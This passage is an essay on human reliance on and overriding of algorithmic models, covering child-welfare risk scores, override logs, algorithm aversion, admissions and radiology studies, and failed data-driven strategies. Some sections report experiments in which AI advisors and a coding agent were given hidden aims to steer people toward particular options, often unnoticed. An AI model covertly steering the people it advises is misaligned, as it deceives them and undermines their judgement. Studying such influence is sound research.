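A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe what child-welfare hotline staff do when a model is wrong. The staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that turns county records into a risk score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

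*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

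Staff corrected overstated scores less reliably, and the correction was clear only at the top of the scale. Reports scored as highest-risk were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

They could do this partly because they knew what the caller had said, and partly because they could open the records that the tool had misread. The study therefore shows that they noticed facts missing from the score, but many of those facts were already in the county's computers, and repairing the queries would supply them. In their fuller analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) also warn that the fault depended partly on the features of the case. Zeros in place of past records would lower scores most for families with long histories, whom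 staff might have investigated anyway.

These staff had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. A county that found its staff good at catching errors in 2017 should therefore not assume that their successors are equally good at it.

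*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with what the tool would have done alone. If the county had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71 per cent of the Black children and 51 per cent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff's decisions produced a gap of 9 points. Some of the staff's reasoning drew on judgement that the tool lacked. For example, one worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to what was happening now, according to an account of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022).

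A smaller gap between Black and white children does not prove that the staff knew more, because deciding by coin toss would have closed it completely. Comparing accuracy did not settle the matter either. At first, the tool alone appeared to be right for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff. The racial gap was still much smaller under the staff, at 7.1 points compared with 17.9 under the tool.

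Even with perfect records, a version of the selective-labels problem from the study of bail judges would remain, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal. The staff also had a different task from the tool, which predicted new reports and foster placements over the next two years, because they also had to judge whether the child was safe now.

### Keeping a log of overrides

An organisation can collect better evidence than most of these researchers had by keeping a log. Allegheny already had the beginnings of one, because caseworkers made their own recommendation before running the tool and supervisors had to document why they rejected a high-risk flag. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors rejected the flag for 21 per cent of flagged children.

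A useful log records the data the model had, its recommendation, the person's own prediction before seeing that recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override, and the eventual outcome. It should include cases where the person and the model agreed, because the swap test requires them. The brake buyer's prediction should be specific enough to check later, such as: "Supplier says a garage chain will start fitting this part. I expect 140 a month by June." The retailer should also keep a random sample of dropped parts in a few stores, as in the car-parts trial, so that the log includes their outcomes.

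The simplest way to use the log is to count how many overrides turned out to be right, as Meehl did. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, more than half of the overrides must be right for them to improve on the model's decisions. The table shows roughly how many overrides the retailer needs for a four-in-five chance of confirming that more than half are right, using a test with at most a one-in-20 chance of being passed by luck.

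| Share of overrides that are right in the long run | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 630 |
| 60% | 160 |
| 70% | 40 |
| 80% | 18 |

A buyer who makes two overrides a month and is right 60 per cent of the time would need almost seven years to prove it. Pooling several buyers' overrides is quicker, but it can hide one good buyer among several poor ones. The overrides also have to be fairly independent, because 40 overrides based on the same tip about the same garage chain are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

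The swap test can need even more cases, because most pairs are uninformative. In the emergency-room study, only six of 100 pairs were informative, and the doctors were right in five of them (p = 0.061). With 250 pairs, or 500 patients, 13 were informative and the doctors were right in 12 (p = 0.003). So few pairs were informative largely because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

Sorting overrides by reason can show the retailer what to add to the model. If overrides based on suppliers' calls are usually right and the rest are not, the system needs a field for suppliers' calls. But a retailer that tests 20 worthless reasons separately can expect one to pass by luck, so it should require stronger evidence for each, as Schechtman and colleagues did when they tested 20 kinds of help. The retailer should also accept "hunch" as a reason, since people can know something and explain it wrongly,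 as Polanyi's electric-shock experiments showed.

When the retailer replaces its model, the old count of successful overrides no longer applies, because the new model may already account for what the buyer knew. But if the log contains her own predictions, the retailer can run the new model on the old cases, pair those that get the same forecast, and test her again without waiting for new cases.

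## Do people follow models too little or too much?

In Campagner and colleagues' seven data sets, doctors who were wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer about two times in three. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion: giving a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice would get from a person. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when told it came from a model. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared the model with different things and differed in whether people had seen it fail.

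### After a visible mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five experiments in which participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their reward would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's, sometimes their own. The model was more accurate on average, and most participants who had seen no forecasts chose it. Those who had watched it forecast, and seen it make mistakes, chose it less often, even if they had also watched the person do worse.

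Participants in this study forgave their own mistakes, or another person's, more readily than the model's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this result concerns only the effect of seeing a model err, though later writers often cite it as proof that people distrust models in general.

Losing some confidence in a model after a mistake is reasonable, especially for someone who expected it to be nearly perfect. But the mistake matters to the choice only if the alternative would have made fewer. The stock-control system is right in 80 of 100 decisions and the buyer in 70, with both right in 60. Over ten decisions, a manager should expect the system to make two mistakes. The buyer will still do better than the system about 18 per cent of the time and equally well about 20 per cent of the time, so in nearly two in five such trials the manager will see no sign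 that the system is better. Short trials can't fully explain why people abandon models, though, because some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did so just after seeing the model beat a person.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers had participants choose between relying on their own forecasts and relying on those of an imperfect model. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Even very small adjustments were enough, and allowing bigger ones made little difference to how many people chose the model, so people seemed to want some control without caring much about the amount.

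A retailer can estimate roughly how much accuracy it would lose by letting a buyer adjust the system's forecasts slightly. Suppose the system's typical error is 10 units, the buyer's is 20, and she may move each forecast up or down by as much as five. If her adjustments are worthless and she always uses the full five units, the typical error rises to about 11.2, still far below 20. Allowing adjustments is therefore worthwhile if she would otherwise ignore the system, but the firm gains nothing if she would have used it anyway. The demand planners' small adjustments suggest that many of hers will be worthless.

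### The same number from another source

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everybody got the same advice, 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

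The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it came from "an algorithm" and 30% of the way when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would end up at 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

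People also preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's when they forecast how songs would rank in the charts and when they predicted how a stranger would rate a potential date. Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to guess the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers predicted the opposite. The preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts who make forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

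The experiments differ in two ways, either of which could explain much of the difference in their results. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they could move part of the way towards its figure instead of handing over the whole decision. Most people give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's advice, so participants who must choose between a model and their own judgement can appear "averse" to the model even if they would have discounted a human adviser more. People may not always turn away from a model after seeing it make a mistake. In an older study that Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred the arguments of an "expert system" after it had erred.

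In the photograph experiment, 163 was the average of 415 guesses. If all those guesses were equally good and their errors independent, a participant who wanted to be accurate should have given her own guess a weight of 1 in 416. Real guesses share some errors, so hers deserved rather more weight than that, but hardly the 55 per cent that participants in the algorithm group gave theirs. They preferred the algorithm to people, which is appreciation by one definition, but they still followed it too little, which is aversion by the other. However, nobody had told them how many guesses were behind the number.

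### Which tasks people will give to AI

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, used a meta-analysis of 163 studies, covering 442 measured effects and 82,078 people, to try to reconcile the findings. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person at the task and don't think the task calls for treating someone as an individual.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27, and otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. These figures are Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations, like Hedges' g. If ratings are bell-shaped, a random person rating the AI would be more favourable than a random person rating the human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case. In the second, the person rating the human would be more favourable about 64 per cent of the time.

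According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They resist it for skin-cancer diagnosis and film recommendations, which feel personal, even though AI may be at least as good as people at these tasks. A recruiter and an applicant can also disagree about using AI to sort CVs, because the recruiter sees the task as routine and the applicant sees it as a judgement on her life. By this account, we would expect the brake buyer to be glad to hand over her forecasts, unless she sees each brake part as a unique case, as Allport saw each delinquent.

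Independent coders, rather than the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personal treatment. The ratings therefore show which kinds of task went with which reaction, but not what the participants were thinking. They will also date quickly, because people's views of what AI can do change over time.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, looked for that change over time in a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments, with 440 effects and 76,142 participants. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion faded to near zero in the latest years, particularly for judgements of how competent AI is. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments, so answers to imaginary scenarios may be a poor guide to how people behave in a shop.

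The two reviews have conflicting findings about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. Both could be right if people like robots for tasks where they trust a machine and dislike them for other tasks, but a firm could then learn little about its own robot from either average.

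### Saying and doing

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. If a manager asks buyers whether they trust a new system, they might praise it but still often override its recommendations.

Knowing how often the buyer follows the system isn't enough to judge her reliance on it either. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of recent economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that reliance should be judged by whether it is warranted, which means relying on AI when it improves the decision and holding back when its output is unreliable. Suppose the system's advice is the better choice in 70 per cent of cases, and the buyer follows it in exactly 70 per cent. If she picks those cases no better than at random, she makes the better choice only 58 per cent of the time. Following the system every time would get her to 70. She follows it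 too little in some cases and too much in others, which her overall rate doesn't reveal. People who blend their own view with a model's in a fixed proportion have much the same problem.

Irlenbusch also warns against treating every refusal to follow a model as a mistake. People may object to a machine making a decision because of concerns about dignity or responsibility, even if they don't doubt its accuracy.

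People are also poor judges of how strongly advice has influenced them. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. They then consulted one of three AI advisors and rated the options again. One advisor was neutral. The other two had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and one of those also used established techniques of influence.

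The two dishonest advisors made the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. If 10 per cent of people had preferred it at first, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to 36 per cent. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent and 78.9 per cent of participants still called these advisors helpful, not so far below the 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. A firm that judged its AI advisor by satisfaction scores could fail to tell a dishonest advisor from a neutral one.

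Experience does not necessarily help people notice when a number has influenced their judgement. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers once gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the false prices influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the house and the neighbourhood.

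### Radiologists who would not be told

Professionals have more to lose from a bad decision than participants guessing weights, and they often have evidence of their own. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average. Yet the AI was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, according to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025).

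The Atlantic's explanation is that the doctors didn't know when to defer. They often overrode the AI when it was confident, which is when overriding is riskiest. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, even though both came partly from the same image. Amin and colleagues later built this second error, called correlation neglect, into their theory. That AI is now several generations old, so its accuracy can't be used to judge today's systems. But both errors were in the radiologists' judgment, and giving too little weight to a better AI would do more harm.

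Advice can also make skilled people perform worse. The Transmitter describes another study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

### A coin toss in the admissions office

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score changes real decisions at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, and its admissions officers had more applications than before. In the 2021–22 cycle, they saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the university would have been to admit a similar applicant in the past.

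Because it would have been unethical to deliberately show officers a worse score for some applicants, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants, and these scores differed by an average of about two points on the ten-point scale. A virtual coin toss decided which model's score officers saw, so when the models disagreed, chance determined whether officers saw the better or the worse score.

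Seeing the better score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.21). Bigger gaps between the two models' scores did not produce a consistent effect either. The estimated effect was positive when one model's score was five points higher and negative when the other's was five points higher.

Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.0 per cent got in when the officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher one. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but the university admits so few applicants that an effect of one point would have raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. The trial shows that the score did not dictate admissions decisions, but a moderate influence could have gone undetected.

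The models also disagreed mostly about mid-range applicants, few of whom had much chance whichever score the officers saw. The researchers therefore looked separately at applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and again found no clear effect.

The trial also doesn't show why the officers' decisions stayed steady. They may have ignored the score, or they may have used it while recognizing that a 6 and an 8 are not very different. Every officer saw some score, so the comparison can't show how seeing a score, rather than none, affected admissions. And because admissions officers weigh many aims and there is no agreed right answer, nobody can say whether following the score more closely would have improved their decisions.

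The evidence from courts is similar. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. They also cite work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where risk scores lengthened some sentences and shortened others. But the Virginia judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

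### Fifty analysts and a hidden preference

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a trial with a very different result. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advisory service for an imaginary farming co-operative. The co-operative's board would extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and otherwise close it, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

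The analysts had to make four choices on the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in the two groups | Differences in level, adjusted statistically |
| Whom to cover | Farms that had enrolled | All member farms |
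| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Bigger producers more |

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting any data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin tosses or the instructions.

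The analysts chose the agent's side in 86 per cent of the four choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. They would sometimes have picked that side anyway, so the agent determined fewer than 86 per cent of the choices. If it determined a fixed share and the analysts made the rest independently, that share is 72 per cent, because they would also match the agent on half of the remaining 28 per cent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that 60 per cent of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, compared with only about 7 per cent when it agreed.

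When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although most recalled their decisions accurately. Like the estate agents, the analysts had good professional reasons to offer, but they may have thought that a justification should give arguments without saying where they came from.

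The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts whose agent favoured extending the service were about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend doing so, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, the trial could well have missed a real effect of that size.

The agent could influence the recommendation without arguing for it, because the four earlier choices changed the estimate. Analysts will tend to recommend extending the service if they find a 5 per cent gain in yield per hectare, and closing it if they find a 2 per cent gain in yield per unit of cost. In an unplanned analysis, the four coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

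### Why the officers held firm

Both studies randomised what professionals saw, and neither had a right answer to score them against. Most of the other conditions differed.

| | Admissions officers | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI supplied | A number from 1 to 10 | Arguments, code and finished results |
| Other evidence | Essays, recommendation letters, the applicant's background | The data that the agent also had |
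| Time | A busy season with rising application numbers | About an hour for the whole analysis |
| Main measure | Final admission | Four choices along the way |

A score of 8 does not come with reasons, so an officer who wants to follow it still has to find grounds in the file for admitting the applicant. The agent gave the analysts reasons along with its advice. It influenced them by "making the case for only one option", as its designers put it, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

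The agent also did the work. It gave its view before the analyst had taken one on 77 per cent of the choices, and on 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In many of those cases, the analyst seems to have accepted a choice by letting the work continue, not because the agent persuaded them. Asking for the other option would have taken one more sentence and perhaps a few minutes, but someone had to notice that it existed.

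The officers read recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which were not in the model's training data. Someone with independent information ought to move less towards a model's view, for the same reason that the brake buyer's forecast deserved more weight when her errors were unrelated to the system's. The analysts knew their statistical methods but were new to farming, and because the co-operative was imaginary, experience could not have told them what its board cared about. They had little reason of their own to prefer one option. It could therefore have been sensible for the officers to hold firm and for the analysts to comply.

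Time pressure probably matters less than expected. The officers were short of time too, so if time pressure alone made people follow a number, they should have followed theirs. But an officer reads the file whatever the score is, so disregarding the score adds no work, while an analyst who disregards the agent has to redo part of the analysis.

Some of the contrast also comes from which figures got the most attention. The admissions study measured only final decisions. The analysts' trial also found no statistically clear effect on final recommendations, although its estimate was much larger. A better comparison would give one group of analysts only the name of the agent's preferred option, give a second group the arguments as well, and give a third the finished code. If the second group followed the agent much more than the first, the arguments would be the likely cause. If only the third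 group did, the likely cause would be the convenience of having finished code.

### Could the analysts have been wrong?

Both options in the trial were defensible by design, so following the agent was never an error in the way that keeping a wrong diagnosis is. The trial shows who made the choices, but not whether the analysts should have chosen differently. It also provides little evidence about people with private information. A buyer who has just spoken to a supplier might defend her forecast much harder than an analyst with no stake in whether to count farms or hectares.

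The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent with much of the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports serious flaws of method or code in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without the agent and, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), they chose to. Still, an analyst who watches an agent write sound code for an hour may start to trust it on questions that skill at coding doesn't qualify it to answer.

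There are other reasons for some caution about the trial. Its agents had secret instructions to take sides, which ordinary agents do not get. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. Analysts with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably harder to sway, but 50 people are too few to rule out such differences.

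Expertise did help in a different kind of study. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals think aloud as they used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. An expert can spot an invalid solution by checking, but the agent in the Anthropic trial made no invalid choices, so experts who checked its work would have accepted all of them.

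An agent can be biased even without a hidden instruction. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Experienced analysts have habits too, but their habits differ, and a board that commissions two reports hopes to benefit from those differences. If ten co-operatives each hired an analyst who used this agent, the ten reports would probably measure productivity in the same way and agree about much else, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the service works.

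## Why have data-driven strategies failed?

Studies of overrides cover thousands of small decisions about spare parts, discounts and bail. People who distrust models are often thinking of large plans that went wrong while the figures looked good, as in the German forests Scott described. Four later cases are well documented: the American military's scoring of Vietnamese hamlets, New York's closing of fire companies in the 1970s, Google's flu estimates, and Zillow's use of an algorithm to buy houses.

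### Officers who graded their own districts

In January 1967, American officials in South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to track "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the government's control. Each month, the American adviser in every district graded each of its hamlets on 18 indicators of military, political, economic and social conditions. Provincial staff reviewed the grades, and a computer in Saigon turned them into scores.

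This resembles the division of labour that Dawes favoured, in which people on the spot judge the inputs and a fixed rule combines them. But an adviser who had come to improve a district was also grading his own work. When people's careers depend on a measure, they tend to find ways of raising it without advancing the real aim, a pattern known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

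The best early evidence doesn't support the popular use of the hamlet scores as an example of the law. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports a field test that began in August 1967. The researchers visited advisory teams in 40 districts, and students from Saigon University interviewed people in the hamlets. The researchers compared the advisers' grades with the views of villagers, hamlet chiefs and their own analysts. They found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades or that grades crept upwards during an adviser's tour. Security grades were reasonably reliable for following trends. Development grades were less so, and some indicators were too doubtful to use for a single hamlet.

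The army paid for this study, and the system was only seven months old when the fieldwork began. Slow inflation of the grades would also have been hard to detect. Suppose half the hamlets are secure and their security doesn't change for a year. If advisers wrongly upgrade 1 per cent of the insecure hamlets each month, the reported share of secure hamlets rises from 50 to almost 56 per cent. Someone comparing grades with villagers' opinions in any one month would probably miss the error.

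Pool and colleagues recognised that advisers might be tempted to exaggerate progress. They recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy rather than progress, and warned commanders who wanted better reports to avoid "the appearance of a call to show progress". They also found that advisers changed the most grades at the beginning and in the middle of their tours, so some of the apparent change in the hamlets probably came from American advisers seeing them differently. They suggested marking a grade with an asterisk if it had changed only because the adviser had changed his mind.

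Nobody had an independent measure of pacification, so the only possible test was whether observers agreed. Villagers presumably knew best who controlled their hamlet at night, but their knowledge entered the system only through a foreign officer, whom they might not have wanted to tell. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese gave more reliable grades.

The system was highly controversial even at the time, according to *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022). It was one of dozens that fed computers in Saigon, and War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that nobody could make sense of all the data without a clearer strategy. But the scores did contain information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a much later study, used them to show that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled the area, as existing theories predicted, and scores based on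 wishful thinking would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Better local knowledge might have helped send aid to the right hamlets, but it probably would not have changed the result of the war. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion by the North's army, which even perfect hamlet scores could not have stopped.

### Response times in New York

New York's fire department received 116,000 alarms in 1963 and 227,000 in 1968, with almost no increase in firefighting resources. That year the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its military work. The department's aim was to save lives and property, but fatal fires are rare and damage depends on many things besides the fire service. The analysts therefore mostly compared plans by response time, which they could measure and predict. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness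 with Management Science*, call response time the "key proxy". Kolesar was a member of the RAND team, and their article partly defends its work.

The team's most useful discovery was a simple rule for the distance that fire engines travel:

average distance = k × √(area / number of companies available),

where k is a constant. If an area has 16 companies available and the city closes one, the average distance rises by about 3 per cent, because √(16/15) is about 1.03. If an area of the same size has only four, closing one adds about 15 per cent. Judged by response time alone, the cheapest companies to lose are those that stand close together. An account on the website of the fire officers' union, the UFOA, describes the same logic. RAND's analysts looked for areas with "favorable response times", where the city could close a company and still respond as fast as in other areas with similar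 hazards.

But fire companies may be close together because the area has a lot of fires. On a night when fires keep ten of the 16 companies busy, closing one of the remaining six adds about 10 per cent to the average distance, instead of the 3 per cent it adds when all 16 are available. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) accounted for this by including the alarm rate and the time that companies spent on each alarm. But the simpler model that played a central role in later closings calculated "static" response times, which do not track companies from one fire to the next.

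Arriving quickly is also only part of fighting a fire. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* found that the share of fires already serious when the first crew arrived typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile the crew travelled. If that is a relative increase, 50 serious fires in every 1,000 would become 52 or 53. Closing a fire company in a crowded district adds much less than a mile, so by this measure it does almost no harm. But the measure leaves out whether enough crews arrive to keep the fire from spreading next door, and whether those crews are exhausted. Some companies were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year.

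In 1968, under pressure from the unions, New York's fire department opened 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods, mostly as second crews for overworked ones. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) quotes a 1970 report by Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx. Kirby expected the Bronx's new companies to absorb much of the coming rise in fires, but warned that they did not address its causes, such as bad housing and poor sanitation. When the city later closed companies, the firefighters' union and residents sued and lost. Green and Kolesar say the strength of the analysis behind the closures helped defeat them.

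The union had useful knowledge, but it also had jobs to protect. It had resisted even RAND's attempt to measure how fast fire engines travelled, and some stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls. The analysts went to fires, slept in firehouses and sat beside the dispatchers, so they did not ignore people on the spot. As early as 1970, Carter and Ignall's *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* discussed using internal measures as proxies for wider aims.

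In November 1972 New York disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten companies. The Wallaces, who study public health, argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires and abandonment in poor neighbourhoods. The journalist Joe Flood makes a similar argument in his book *The Fires*.

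In *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe defends the department and its chief, John O'Hagan. By her count, the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. She says the department disbanded seven of the 12 backup companies that Flood focuses on and redeployed the other five. Fire deaths across the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, although the department had lost nearly a fifth of its firefighters.

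The figures on both sides are inconclusive. Wolfe's count for the Bronx includes companies that opened before the cuts began, and a citywide total can hide severe damage in a few districts. Fires in buildings fell from about 57,000 in 1976 to 45,000 in 1978, while the closings were still in force. That is evidence against the closings as the main cause, unless the worst areas had little left to burn. Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* describes another explanation, the historian Bench Ansfield's argument that landlords burned buildings whose insurance was worth more than the property.

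The city would probably have made cuts even without a model, because RAND did not cause the budget crisis and the mayor's office was asking for closings. Taking Kirby's view more seriously might have spared some fire companies in the areas with the most fires. How many buildings that would have saved depends on how much of the burning came from weaker fire protection, which the two sides dispute.

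### A flu model and a changing search engine

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and built a model from 45 of the terms.

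With so many candidate search terms, some will match by luck. Among 50 million terms, a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about 50 times, which is more than the number of terms the model used. Searches about high-school basketball followed the flu closely because both peak in winter, so the engineers removed them by hand. But the model still relied partly on the season and missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread outside the winter months.

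Google updated the model that year, but its later errors were worse. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures.

The most likely cause of the overestimates is that Google had changed its search engine. In June 2011 the company said it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead a person with a cold to search for flu. If there used to be 200 flu searches for every 1,000 patients, and there were 300 after the change, a model fitted to the old pattern would estimate 1,500 patients when there were only 1,000. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

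Statisticians call this drift, meaning that the relationship a model learned has changed since its training. Engineers elsewhere in Google knew that they had changed the search engine, and the doctors and laboratories that reported to the CDC knew how much flu there was. Both facts were missing from the model, though the second was available because the CDC published its figures every week. The model's errors also followed a pattern, so last week's error helped to predict this week's.

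Using that information would have made a large difference. The table shows the average error of three methods, in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Projection from older CDC data | 0.311 |
| Both together, corrected for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

Projecting the old CDC figures forward instead of using Google's model would have cut the error by about a third. Correcting the model would have cut it by more than half. So the searches contained information that the doctors' reports lacked, even though the model built on them was failing badly. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

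### The houses that Zillow could buy

Zillow runs a property website that shows an estimated value for about 100 million American homes. In 2018 it began to buy houses for cash, renovate them and resell them. In November 2021 it closed this business, Zillow Offers, and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Zillow had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

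A company that buys houses by algorithm can overpay even if its estimates are right on average, because the owner knows things it doesn't, such as damp in the cellar or noise from next door. Zhang, Lu and Gui point out in *iBuyer vs Agent* that a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer has to rely on what the seller reports. Owners whose houses are worse than they look will gladly accept, while those whose houses are better than they look will sell elsewhere, a problem economists call adverse selection.

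Suppose an algorithm values three houses at $300,000 each. They are really worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, so the algorithm is right on average. Each owner knows what their house is worth and will accept up to $10,000 less for a quick sale. The table shows what happens if the company makes all three owners the same offer.

| Offer | Houses it buys | Their average value | Gain or loss per house |
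|---|---|---|---|
| $310,000 | All three | $300,000 | −$10,000 |
| $300,000 | The two cheaper ones | $290,000 | −$10,000 |
| $290,000 | The two cheaper ones | $290,000 | 0 |
| $280,000 | The cheapest | $280,000 | 0 |
| $270,000 | The cheapest | $280,000 | +$10,000 |

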